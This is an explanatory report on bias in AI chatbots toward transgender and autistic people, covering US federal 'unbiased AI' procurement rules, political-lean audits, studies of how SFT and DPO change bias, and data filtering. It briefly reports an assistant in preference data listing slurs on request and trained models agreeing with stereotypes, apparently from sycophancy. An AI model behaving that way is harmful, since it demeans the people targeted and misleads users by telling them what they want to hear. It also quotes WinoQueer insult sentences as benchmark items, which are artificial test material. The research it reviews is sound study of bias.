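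The White House budget office's guidance to agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), leaves out the executive order's list. Its neutrality principle refers only to "ideological dogmas", without naming DEI or "transgenderism". Read alone, that wording would also count against a developer who trained a model to disparage transgender people. But agencies still have to implement the order, so a cautious vendor will take both documents into account.

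### Claims that chatbots already favor one side

Critics on the right argue that chatbots already take the pro-transgender side. Some are gender-critical, meaning they think sex should matter more than gender identity in law and language. *Popular AI Chat Bot Gives Unsettling Answers When Asked Basic Questions*, an article in the conservative Western Journal, reports that ChatGPT answered "They are women" when asked whether transgender women are women. ChatGPT also wrote that the idea of a fundamental difference between transgender and cisgender women "is not supported by scientific evidence".

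These two answers have different problems. Whether transgender women are women depends on what "woman" means, and people who agree on every biological fact can disagree about that. The critics have a fair point that a chatbot with a huge audience shouldn't present one definition as the only possible one. The statement about science is worse because it is misleading by any definition. For example, transgender and cisgender women often need different medical screening, and a chatbot that denied this could harm a transgender patient. Both camps therefore have a reason to want that statement corrected. The reply came from an early version of ChatGPT, and a single reply can't show how often the model answers this way.

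Broader measurements do find a lean to the left. In June 2026, *The Washington Post* tested several models with more than two dozen political questions that researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had developed (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds* (Wulfsohn, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. Gemini gave both sides more than 90% of the time. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in 57%. Even Grok 4.3 and Gab's Arya, whose makers market them to conservatives, argued for the left more often than for the right.

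The *Post* limited answers to 30 words, as AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* points out, which leaves little room for a second argument. The limit can't explain the gap between ChatGPT and Gemini, because it applied to both. A more serious problem is that the test classified arguments by political side, so it couldn't distinguish a slanted answer from a correct answer that supports one party. The published summaries also give no separate result for gender, and a model that leans left on taxes could be balanced on gender questions such as sports teams, or the reverse. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the test.

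The studies that do cover transgender people weren't designed to measure political lean. In the Quora study, for example, the chatbots' answers were mostly supportive, which is a slant only if they should have answered differently.

QueerAF's *In the 'room of one' that AI chats create* (2026) adds accuracy ratings to the chatbot test described earlier. It rated four in five of the answers fully accurate and found nothing acutely harmful in two-thirds. Turner, who led the test, argues that an answer can be accurate "in a narrow sense" and still be distorted by what it emphasizes. In one example, a fictional mother asked Gemini about a school's rule that her transgender child must use either a toilet matching the sex recorded at birth or a separate one. Gemini's answer was that this was normal and that she should make sure the separate toilet was practical rather than object to the rule. Even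 if the answer described the rule correctly, advising her not to object was a choice, as advising her to fight the school would have been.

Both camps therefore complain about emphasis, which is much harder to measure than error. QueerAF's raters looked for harm to transgender people. A gender-critical team could score the same answers for harm to women's sports or parents' rights and get a different total.

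OpenAI and Anthropic both committed in 2025 to having their models treat opposing political views fairly, and xAI promotes Grok as "truth-seeking". Schaul concludes that the leanings the *Post* found can conflict with such promises. A common test of these promises uses pairs of prompts. For example, a tester asks a model to argue that transgender girls should play on girls' teams, then that they shouldn't, and compares the length, quality and disclaimers of the two essays. This detects a model that helps one side and lectures the other, but not one that invents statistics equally readily for both. It also doesn't show which view the model gives when a user asks what is fair.

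A developer could also stop claiming neutrality and disclose its choices. Ceren Budak, who studies political behavior online, argues in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* that companies should make their value systems clear so that "we know what we are using". Disclosure wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the values are wrong, but it would let users and employers make an informed choice.

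### The federal rules at the end of 2026

OMB gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. Vendors must supply basic documents, such as an acceptable use policy, and give users a way to report violations. Agencies can ask for more, including system instructions and the results of prompt-pair tests on political topics. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

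Agencies have since written their own contract terms, which differ. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued in May, requires that default answers not promote or disadvantage any viewpoint. Vendors must test for "ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias", and the department can withhold payment if they don't fix a violation. The testing requirement combines equal treatment with balance, but a model can meet one standard and fail the other. For example, it could give transgender and cisgender employees equally good help with their health insurance and still argue only one side of the debate over transgender people in sports.

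The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has softened its AI contract clause. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to the draft, and some of their objections were about its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause mostly drops that phrase and the ban on partisan judgments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately. But the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a term that could be read to cover almost every mention of gender identity or none. The clause took effect on October 19, and a formal rulemaking is to follow (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*).

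In its October 20 memo, the Pentagon, by contrast, calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplies contract language for enforcing the principles, though commands can adapt the wording (Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A company that sells to all three buyers has to either offer one model that satisfies the strictest of them or maintain separate versions.

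There is little sign that any of this has changed how models answer. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes political quizzes given to seven chatbots and concludes that all except Grok had "not evolved significantly" in response to the shift in Washington. The *Post* test that found a political lean in ChatGPT came three months after OMB's deadline. Neither test isolates questions about transgender people or covers the versions that companies sell to the government, which might run under different instructions. No test seems to have compared one company's answers on gender before and after the order. Changing a model's answers would be technically easy, since the researcher David Rozado found that a small amount of customized training data could shift a model's apparent politics (Mind Matters (2024)).

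Weak enforcement may be one reason for the lack of change. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026), whose organization campaigns on AI policy, objects that vendors evaluate themselves and that agencies need to revise existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Hickok also points out that the administration expanded its use of Grok after civil society groups reported that the chatbot had produced Holocaust denial talking points. That expansion makes it harder to believe that officials are applying the neutrality principle evenly.

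### What evidence can and can't settle

Evidence can settle some of this dispute. Researchers can count how often a model misgenders users, and test whether it ranks equally urgent patients differently or misreports a medical review. People who disagree about what a woman is should be able to accept the results. Neither a conservative who wants truthful AI nor GLAAD has a reason to defend a chatbot that invents a statistic about transgender people or hides a medical difference that transgender patients need to know about.

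Evidence can't decide which contested view a model should express, or even which questions count as contested. Public disagreement is a poor guide on factual questions, because a majority can be wrong about a treatment's effects. It is a better guide on questions of value, but still a limited one, since nearly everyone thinks some positions don't deserve equal time. Any policy of balance therefore requires first deciding what is open to debate. GLAAD and the White House disagree about that, and a more careful audit would not settle their disagreement.

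Developers don't need to settle this dispute for most requests. If someone asks for a birthday poem for a transgender friend, an answer that brings up sports or puberty blockers is worse for readers of any politics. The dispute matters most for the smaller set of questions that are explicitly about policy. A sensible default for those is to report the evidence with its uncertainty, then describe each main position in terms its supporters would recognize. GLAAD would say that this concedes too much, and it does mean that a transgender user may have to read arguments against their own rights.

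### Deficit and difference views of autism

The dispute over autism is similar but less political. The deficit view follows the medical model of disability. Under the difference view, as in the social model, other people should accommodate autistic traits. Technical researchers such as Rizvi treat the deficit view as a source of bias in AI, while some parents whose autistic children need constant care complain that the difference view leaves their children out. The July 2025 order doesn't mention autism or disability. The *Post* measured whether chatbots lean left or right, but nobody seems to have done the same for these two views of autism.

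Suppose a parent asks whether their autistic son should have therapy to stop him flapping his hands. Evidence can show whether the therapy reduces flapping and whether it causes distress, but it can't show that flapping is a problem. An answer that goes straight to treatment options is based on the assumption that it is. Advice about a party can be based on the same assumption. One answer might encourage the user to practice small talk, while another might suggest leaving when the noise gets tiring, and each reflects a different idea of a good outcome.

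Some facts about autism have also become political. In September 2025 Trump told pregnant women to avoid acetaminophen because of a link to autism that most specialists consider unproven. A model that reports the specialists' view is truthful, but it contradicts the president whose agencies decide whether the model is neutral.

Training models to prefer the difference view would create its own errors. Some autistic people call their autism a disability or a disorder and want help with it, and a chatbot that corrected their language would fail the standard of respect. The model can follow these users' own descriptions, but it can't do that for an autistic man who doesn't speak or write. If a parent describes him, the model has only the parent's account, and autistic strangers who object to that account may or may not be right about him.

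## Comparing the same model before and after alignment training

Testing a finished chatbot can't show which training stage produced a bias, and most developers don't release earlier versions. When a developer does, researchers can give each version the same prompts and see where the answers change. *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of this kind for bias against transgender and nonbinary people. It tests whether alignment training, here meaning SFT and preference training, removes the bias a model picks up in pretraining or adds to it.

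### Four versions of each model

Ovalle and colleagues used two sizes of Llama, with 7 and 13 billion weights, and two of Pythia, with 2.8 and 6.9 billion. The company Contextual AI had published four versions of each, for a total of 16 models: the base model, which had only pretraining; one with SFT; one with DPO applied directly to the base model; and one with SFT followed by DPO.

In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) used the same three preference datasets throughout training, and they took the example answers for SFT from those that people had preferred. SFT and DPO therefore trained the models on much the same material in different ways. All four versions of a model also share the same pretraining, so any difference between them beyond chance comes from the later stages.

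### Negative portrayals at each stage

The first experiment used 90,000 openings from the TANGO dataset, in which a named person discloses a gender identity. The openings combine 100 names, 18 phrasings and 50 identity labels. Forty-six are gender-diverse labels, such as "agender" and "transfeminine", and the other four are the binary labels "girl", "woman", "boy" and "man". Each model continued each opening five times, and a classifier judged whether the continuation portrayed the person positively, neutrally or negatively. The table shows the percentage of negative portrayals for the gender-diverse labels minus the percentage for the binary ones.

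| Model | Base | SFT only | DPO only | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.73 | 14.58 | 10.90 | 14.73 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.34 | 12.53 | 7.98 | 15.51 |
| Llama 7B | 7.02 | 10.16 | 6.84 | 13.59 |
| Llama 13B | 3.86 | 12.28 | 9.48 | 13.06 |

Llama 13B changed the most. Its gap more than tripled after SFT, and the small further rise after DPO could be due to chance. In Llama 7B, both stages widened the gap. In Pythia 6.9B, only DPO after SFT clearly widened it. Pythia 2.8B had exactly the same gap at the end as at the start.

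In Ovalle and colleagues' figures, DPO without SFT clearly reduced the gap only in the two Pythia models, although they write that it did so significantly in three of the four models. Llama 7B's drop from 7.02 to 6.84 is well within the margin of error, and Llama 13B's gap more than doubled. Results for DPO alone are also a poor guide to ordinary chatbots, because Ethayarajh and colleagues found that DPO always needs SFT first for the best results. The last column is closest to normal practice.

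The four base models start almost 11 points apart in bias but finish within 2.5 points of one another after SFT and DPO. This later training used the same data for all four and seems to have largely set their final level of bias, though with only four models the convergence could be a coincidence. The paper's title implies instead that a finished model inherits its bias from the base model.

### What the gap measures

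The comparison is between four of the most common words in English and labels such as "gender-retired" and "half-boy", which were rare in the models' training data, so part of the gap may come from the words being unfamiliar. Ovalle and colleagues also ran the continuations through Perspective, the toxicity classifier, and pooled the results for all models after DPO. It flagged 42.3% of the texts for "genderfluid" and 20.1% for "genderqueer", but 8.1% for "nonbinary", 7.2% for "transgender", 3.2% for "woman" and 0.1% for "man". The average over 46 labels therefore probably exaggerates the problem for someone who simply says they are transgender. There are no equivalent figures for the base models, so these results don't show what training changed.

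Another weakness of the comparison makes the gap look too small. Some of the openings use phrases like "came out as", and a person who "came out as a woman" is probably transgender. A reader, and perhaps the model, would therefore take some people in the supposedly binary half of the test to be transgender. At every training stage, the models wrote more negative continuations for this phrasing than for plain statements such as "Alex is genderfluid".

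The classifier measures tone, not prejudice. One opening described someone called Gentle as "living as an out and proud bigender person". The base version of Llama 13B continued with a slow transition that was "important to both of us". The DPO version wrote that Gentle was "living a lie" and afraid of being fired if her bosses found out. The classifier's estimated probability that the text was negative rose from 5% for the base version to over 90% for the DPO version. "Living a lie" is an insult, but fear of being fired is something transgender people experience, and many people in the T3 survey wanted stories to reflect such hardships.

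Ovalle and colleagues read samples of continuations that went from neutral to strongly negative after DPO. The most common themes were social rejection, hardship and sex. Sexual content made up between 3.8% and 27.3% of the sample, depending on the model. About a fifth of the texts fitted none of the harmful themes, so the classifier may have misjudged some of them. The researchers did not sample texts that improved, which would be needed to judge the overall effect.

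Comparing versions of one model protects against some of the classifier's errors. If the classifier marks any text containing "genderqueer" as negative, it will do so for both the base model and the trained one, and subtracting one gap from the other largely cancels the error. The rise from 3.86 to 13.06 is therefore better evidence than either number alone. But the error won't cancel if training also made the model repeat the label more often or write more dramatic stories about everyone.

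### The preference data

Ovalle and colleagues searched the three collections of preference data for words such as "transgender" and "non-binary".

| Collection | Source | Matching items |
|---|---|---|
| SHP | Reddit discussions | 1,043 |
| HH-RLHF | Conversations with an AI assistant, compared for helpfulness and harmlessness | 250 |
| OASST | Conversations collected by the OpenAssistant project | 12 |

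The search terms included "transwoman" but not "trans woman" or "genderfluid", so the true numbers are higher, though still small. The part of HH-RLHF that other researchers have used for similar training has about 100,000 comparisons, of which 250 would be 0.25%.

These counts cover widely varying content. SHP includes arguments about transgender athletes from a forum where people invite others to change their minds, but also a trauma survivor's comment that excluding a transgender woman from a locker room would harm an innocent person. In one HH-RLHF conversation, a user keeps asking for insults for transgender people until the assistant supplies a long list of slurs. The paper does not indicate whether the rater chose or rejected that answer. OASST includes a request for help finding transgender healthcare and housing in Florida, as well as a role-play about a nonbinary dolphin.

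Ovalle and colleagues suspect that SFT on such data teaches models to imitate harmful answers. Suppose a user asks for insults and gets two answers, one with ten slurs and one with two slurs and a warning. A rater who has to pick one will pick the second. DPO uses both answers, so the model can learn that fewer slurs are better. SFT trains the model to imitate only the chosen answer, so it learns to give two slurs and a warning.

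The premise is sound. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) ran Perspective on HH-RLHF and found that 5.7% of the chosen answers were probably toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. But if the explanation were complete, bias should rise with SFT and fall again with DPO. Li and colleagues saw this pattern for general toxicity, but the changes were tiny. In the TANGO test, DPO after SFT didn't clearly reduce the gap in any model, and widened it in two. The hypothesis might explain the effect of SFT on the Llama models, but it can't explain the effect of the DPO that followed. Ovalle and colleagues suggest that the two stages together can strengthen a bias, and leave it to later work to separate the effect of the data from that of the bias already in the model.

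So few items also seem unlikely to move Llama 13B's gap by nine points. The cause may be more general. Reddit threads are often about people's problems, and a model trained on them might learn to turn any unusual detail about a person into a problem. Openings such as "Alex is left-handed and" would help to test this. If the gap also widened for left-handed people, the models would have learned to write sadder stories about anyone unusual, and removing the 1,305 matching items would do little.

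### The reward implied by a DPO model

The second experiment looked for bias in what DPO had taught the models to favor. Preference training tries to make a model produce answers with a high reward without moving it far from a reference model, which is usually the model as it was before this stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to that problem:

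$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the trained model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the reference model's probability for the same answer, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

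$$r(x,y) = \beta\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\right]$$

$Z(x)$ is extremely hard to calculate, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. The rest, $\beta$ times the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, is the implicit reward. That difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, or log ratio for short. DPO adjusts the model's weights to make this loss as small as possible:

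$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

The chosen answer is $y_c$, the rejected answer is $y_r$, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the implicit reward of the chosen answer rises above that of the rejected one. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have the most influence on the weights.

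Anyone who has both models can use the log ratio to calculate a reward for any sentence, including sentences that no rater ever saw. This example uses invented probabilities to compare the insult "Transgender people are unfit for professional work" with the same sentence about cisgender people. The reference model gives the transgender version a probability of 4 in a trillion, and DPO raises it to 12 in a trillion. The ratio is 3, and its natural logarithm is 1.10. Multiplying that by $\beta$, which is 0.1 for these models, gives a reward of 0.110. The cisgender version goes from 1 to 2 in a trillion, for a ratio of 2 and a reward of 0.069. The transgender version has the higher reward, which means DPO encouraged it more.

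### Which version of an insult gets the higher reward

Ovalle and colleagues did this calculation for 15,600 pairs built from WinoQueer, a collection of insulting sentences about LGBTQ+ people. In each pair, one sentence names a gender-diverse group and the other names cisgender people. The table shows how often the sentence naming the gender-diverse group had the higher reward. By chance, this would happen 50% of the time.

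| Model | DPO only | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 57.70% | 50.74% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 71.58% | 61.00% |
| Llama 7B | 83.45% | 77.65% |
| Llama 13B | 74.40% | 91.53% |

All but one of the rates are significantly above 50%, and the models tended to agree on which version of each pair had the higher reward. The reward measures how a sentence's probability changed relative to the reference model, and the test compares only the two sentences in a pair. Llama 13B's rate of 91.53% therefore doesn't show that it learned to insult transgender people in nine cases out of ten. For example, if DPO halves the probability of the transgender insult and cuts that of the cisgender one to a quarter, the logarithms of these changes are −0.69 and −1.39. The test counts this as bias because the transgender version has the higher reward, even though the model has become less likely to produce either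 insult. The rate also ignores the size of the differences, so most of them could be tiny.

Another problem is that the reference model varies. For a model trained with SFT and then DPO, the reference is the SFT version, so the reward can't measure any bias that SFT added. This may be why the two experiments seem to disagree. In all four cases, models with both stages had a wider gap in portrayals than models with DPO alone, but in three of them they had a lower rate of rewarded insults.

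Hardly anyone writes that cisgender people are unfit for professional work. A test that compared the raw probability of that sentence with that of the same sentence about transgender people would mostly measure how rare the cisgender version is. Two recent translations of WinoQueer use raw probabilities, and their scores vary widely. *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports scores for bias against transgender people of 11.8% for GPT-2 and 96.2% for BLOOM-560m, where 50% is neutral. Such a large difference between two general-purpose models probably reflects how they handle rare words as well as what they learned about transgender people.

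The log ratio is better because a word that is rare for both models has a small probability in each, and dividing one by the other removes much of the effect of that rarity. It doesn't remove the effect of training on the word itself. If the preference data discuss transgender people far more than they mention the word "cisgender", training may make "transgender" more likely in any sentence, kind or cruel. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in ten reward models, which score answers during other forms of preference training. When the prompt was to name the best thing ever in one word, all ten gave higher scores to more common words, but after accounting for how positive the words were, the effect was significant in only two. For the worst thing ever, it was significant in eight.

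Christian and colleagues also found that a group's name can affect a reward even when nothing is said about the group. Visitors to a website that ranks thousands of people, things and ideas placed "Black people" at about 200th, while the reward models' average ranking placed it at about 6,600th. The researchers suggest that training against harmful answers may have taught reward models to give such words low rewards in any context. The WinoQueer test, however, found a higher reward for naming a group. Interpreting either result requires separating the effect of the name from the effect of the claim. For WinoQueer, a control could replace each insult with praise, such as "Transgender people are excellent colleagues". If the transgender version also got the higher reward in 90% of those pairs, the original result would mostly reflect the word rather than the insult. Ovalle and colleagues don't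 report such a control.

The prompt also makes the result harder to interpret. The question was which of two groups was "more likely", and the only answers available were an insult about each, so the model could not reject the question. A model could favor the transgender version because it has learned, correctly, that people say such things more often about transgender people.

The gender-diverse group names in this test were "transgender", "nonbinary", "queer" and "lgbtq", so the rates also cover other LGBTQ people. Combining these names could hide large differences between them. *WinoQueer-NL* (2026), the Dutch translation, reports raw-probability scores of up to 97% for transgender and nonbinary identities in some models, and much lower scores for "gay" and "queer".

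### Whether DPO preserves the earlier bias

Ovalle and colleagues then correlated the reference models' preferences with the rewards. They took a positive correlation as a sign that DPO had preserved the bias, since it meant that DPO tended to reward the transgender insult in the pairs where the reference model most favored it. The correlations were 0.19 and 0.21 for the Llama models with DPO alone, and 0.12 and 0.08 with SFT first. All four Pythia correlations were negative. One was close to zero, and the researchers interpreted the other three as DPO correcting the bias.

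Even the highest correlation, 0.21, explains only about 4% of the variation. The negative correlations may be partly an artifact, because the reward is calculated by dividing by the reference model's probability. A sentence that the reference model happens to rate highly therefore gets a lower reward, other things equal, which pushes the correlation below zero even if DPO corrects nothing. Pythia 6.9B with DPO alone has a correlation of −0.18, yet it rewarded the gender-diverse insult in 71.58% of pairs.

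### Other studies of training stages

The study by Li and colleagues comes closest to a replication. They trained three Pythia models and Llama 7B on HH-RLHF, first with SFT and then with either DPO or proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method that uses a separate reward model. They showed each version 1,152 stereotyped statements about 24 groups and asked whether it agreed. Agreement rose from under 40% to over 80% with both methods, mostly because of SFT.

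The researchers suspect that sycophancy caused the rise, since people tend to prefer assistants that agree with them. If so, the trained models might also agree with the opposite statements, and the rise would reflect agreeableness rather than greater prejudice. The study supports the finding that SFT can worsen bias, and suggests that the choice of preference method matters less. But it isn't independent confirmation, because it uses the same two model families as Ovalle and colleagues and one of the same datasets.

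Results for newer models differ. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 saved versions of models, including three sizes of OLMo 2 at every stage from early pretraining to the final round of training. It used pairs of sentences, one stereotyped and one not, and counted how often the model gave the stereotyped one a higher probability. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, bias rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, as the model was learning basic language skills. It then stayed fairly stable through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference training (DPO) and a final round of training on problems with checkable answers.

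They also tested whether later training changes how a model represents a stereotype internally. In three small models, they blurred the word that names the group, which weakened the preference for the stereotype. They then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought the preference back. States copied from the base model did this in the finished model about as well as the finished model's own states, and the same was true in reverse. The researchers conclude that reducing bias effectively requires changes to pretraining.

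These results conflict with the large changes in Llama 13B, but the two studies measure different things. A model can keep the same preference between two ready-made sentences and still write much gloomier stories about genderqueer people after training. The OLMo developers also used different training data. Ovalle and colleagues had only one training run of each version, so they couldn't tell how much a second run would have differed. When Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models that differed only in their random starting conditions, overall bias varied by about 4 points, but bias about physical appearance varied by more than 19.

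The kind of responses compared in the preference data may matter more than the training method. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) examines a preference for harmless options, which isn't a social bias, in two versions of a newer OLMo model with 32 billion weights. In the chat version, the preference barely changed with SFT but jumped with DPO. In the reasoning version, it hardly changed with either. The chat version's preference data compared assistants' replies, while the reasoning version's compared strong and weak solutions to reasoning problems.

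The effect of training meant to reduce bias also depends on the starting model. *BiasFreeBench* (2025) reports that SFT and DPO on examples chosen to reduce bias mostly helped Llama 3.1 8B but almost always made Qwen2.5 7B worse.

Researchers could extend the transgender tests to other preference methods without training new models. Ethayarajh and colleagues also applied their own method, KTO, to models in the same two families. *RewardBench* (2024), a public comparison of reward models, lists KTO versions of Pythia from the collection that Ovalle and colleagues used. KTO needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, rather than a comparison of two answers. With a good enough base model, it can skip SFT without losing quality, so it is an obvious candidate to test if the gap widens during SFT.

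### Evidence on neurodivergent people

None of these studies tracks how a model's treatment of autistic people or people with ADHD or dyslexia changes between training stages. The closest result covers disability in general. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, Yahia and colleagues found a preference for the stereotyped sentence in 33 of 65 disability pairs before training, about chance level, and in 51 of 65 after roughly half a percent of pretraining. The rise is fast, but the sample is small, and the score doesn't separate neurodivergence from blindness or impaired mobility.

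*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven reward models, mostly between July and September 2024. The test questions describe two people and ask which of them did something, sometimes without enough information to tell. All seven models did worse on questions about disabled people than on those about some other groups, such as women. A chatbot trained with such a reward model may learn the same mistakes. But a reward model can score low either by choosing a stereotype or by answering "unknown" when the text makes the answer clear. The models differed greatly in how often they chose "unknown", from one that never did to one that strongly favored it.

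OLMo 3's base, SFT and DPO versions are public, so researchers can compare them directly. They could take the scenario in which a tired user asks whether to skip after-work drinks, and measure how much adding "I am autistic" changes the probability of each answer in each version. If the shift appeared only after DPO, the raters' preference for cautious or soothing answers would be a likely cause. If the base model already showed it, the developers would have to look for the cause in the pretraining text. Researchers could also test "I have asthma" as a control, and "I am transgender" both alone and combined with "I am autistic".

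## Changing the data: filtering, curation and added examples

Comparing training stages can show when a bias appears but not which texts caused it. To identify those texts, researchers have to change the data, train a model on the new version and measure the difference in bias.

### Removing toxic text

The best-known experiments with removing toxic text date from 2021, when a common worry was that text generators would produce insults unprompted. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues made GPT-2 less toxic in four ways. Only one changed the training data, by training the model further on online comments that raters had judged harmless. The other three used the same ratings to steer or filter the model's output.

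The researchers then measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. A rise means the model has become worse at predicting the text. Perplexity rose for harmless tweets in White-aligned English, partly because the ratings came from comments and the test used tweets. It rose much more for harmless tweets in African American English and for those with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". One steering method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 for the White-aligned tweets and 4.3 for tweets that mentioned a minority. The study pools all its identity words, so it has no separate figure for transgender people.

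The cause is the link between group names and "toxic" labels described earlier. A developer who trains a model only on comments without that label gives it few examples of those names in any context, so the model gradually gets worse at using them as people do. Xu and colleagues also dropped comments that 10% to 50% of raters had called toxic, which may have removed many comments with reclaimed slurs, since raters tend to disagree about those.

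Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, filtered the pretraining data instead. They scored every page in C4 with Perspective and trained models with 1.4 billion weights on the 85%, 57% or 22% of pages that passed a mild, medium or strict filter. They then had each model continue harmless prompts 25 times each. The chance that at least one continuation of a prompt scored as toxic fell from 44% without filtering to 17% with the strict filter.

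The strictest filter also made the model about as bad at predicting ordinary web text as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Some of that loss may come from having less training text, and training a model on a random 22% of the pages would show how much. But the loss was uneven. The unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, while the filtered models did worse on both, especially the text about women. Filtering also worsened predictions more for text about Hispanic Americans than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African American English than for those in White-aligned English. Welbl and colleagues didn't test text about transgender or disabled people.

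They also had people rate the output. After strong filtering, most of the continuations that Perspective scored as highly toxic were harmless, and 30% of those it scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". The remaining "toxicity" was largely Perspective's bias, so a stricter filter would mostly have removed more harmless mentions.

Small losses in prediction can also hide a large omission. Suppose a developer filters a model's output and the filter lets through at least a share $\varepsilon$ of what the model writes. Welbl and colleagues prove that the loss per word fragment, a standard measure of prediction error, then rises by at most

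$$-\frac{\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

where $n$ is the length of the text in fragments. If the filter accepts one text in a hundred and each is 100 fragments long, the loss rises by no more than 0.046. The model could almost stop writing about a group and still look nearly unchanged on this measure. The proof covers only output filters, but the researchers think similar concerns apply to filtered training data. A better check is to ask the model for a story about a transgender nurse and read it.

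These models are now old, and none had the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, so the size of the losses probably doesn't carry over to current systems. The mechanism could, because the 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues found that some filters still flag mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people. However, they did not train a model on the filtered text. They recommend that developers publish how often each word list flags each identity group, and test filters on material chosen with members of those groups.

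Clinical writing describes transgender and autistic people as disordered, so removing it from the training data would make a chatbot less insulting. It would also remove knowledge that both groups need, such as information about hormone doses and ADHD medication. Stranisci and colleagues, citing 2026 work by Rathi and Radford, write that filtering out medical text weakens a model's medical abilities.

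### Keeping toxic text and correcting the model later

More recently, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) question whether developers should filter so heavily in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They then tried several ways to make each version less toxic. The table shows Perspective's toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for the models' continuations of prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about 13 groups, including sexual minorities and people with mental disabilities.

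| Later treatment | C4 only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic but the treated ones less toxic, especially after DPO or steering, which shifts a model's internal state away from toxicity as it writes. Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on plenty of abusive text represents abuse more distinctly, so later training can suppress it with little effect on anything else. In the steering tests, the benefit peaked at about 10% 4chan text, and the steered models became more toxic again above that level.

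This weakens the case for strict filters, but it doesn't show that looser ones would benefit transgender people. The main results pool all 13 groups, and Perspective scores text for abuse, so it could miss a story without abusive language in which every transgender character is miserable. The experiment also added abuse to C4 without restoring the harmless pages that the blocklist had deleted. Since C4 exists with and without that filter, researchers could train a model on each version and compare their output about transgender people.

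Developers can also label text instead of deleting it. Li and colleagues compared their method with a 2023 technique by Prabhumoye and colleagues, which adds a sentence before each training text to label it toxic or non-toxic. Developers then ask the trained model for non-toxic text. The technique cut the ToxiGen score from 41.4 to 19.0 but barely changed the score on a second set of prompts. The labels come from Perspective, so a model could learn to treat "I am a transgender woman" as toxic and avoid it when asked for non-toxic text.

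### Turning a community survey into a test

The main experiment with added text is *WinoQueer* (Felkner, Chang and colleagues, 2023). Its sentence pairs supplied the insults for the DPO rewards in the previous section. The researchers surveyed 295 English-speaking LGBTQ+ adults and asked which stereotypes had harmed them. About 20% identified as transgender and 25% as nonbinary, and respondents could choose more than one answer. Most lived in the United States, and older people and people of color were underrepresented.

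The team read the answers and extracted 182 claims, including that transgender people are predatory. They combined these with 11 sentence patterns, 60 first names, three sets of pronouns and nine identity groups. They then paired each resulting sentence with a copy that named a cisgender or straight identity instead. For example, one pair consists of "No one likes transgender people because they are faking their identity" and the same sentence about cisgender people. The full set has 45,540 pairs.

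For text generators, the score of a sentence $S$ is, apart from a constant factor,

$$\text{score}(S) = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid s_{<u_i})$$

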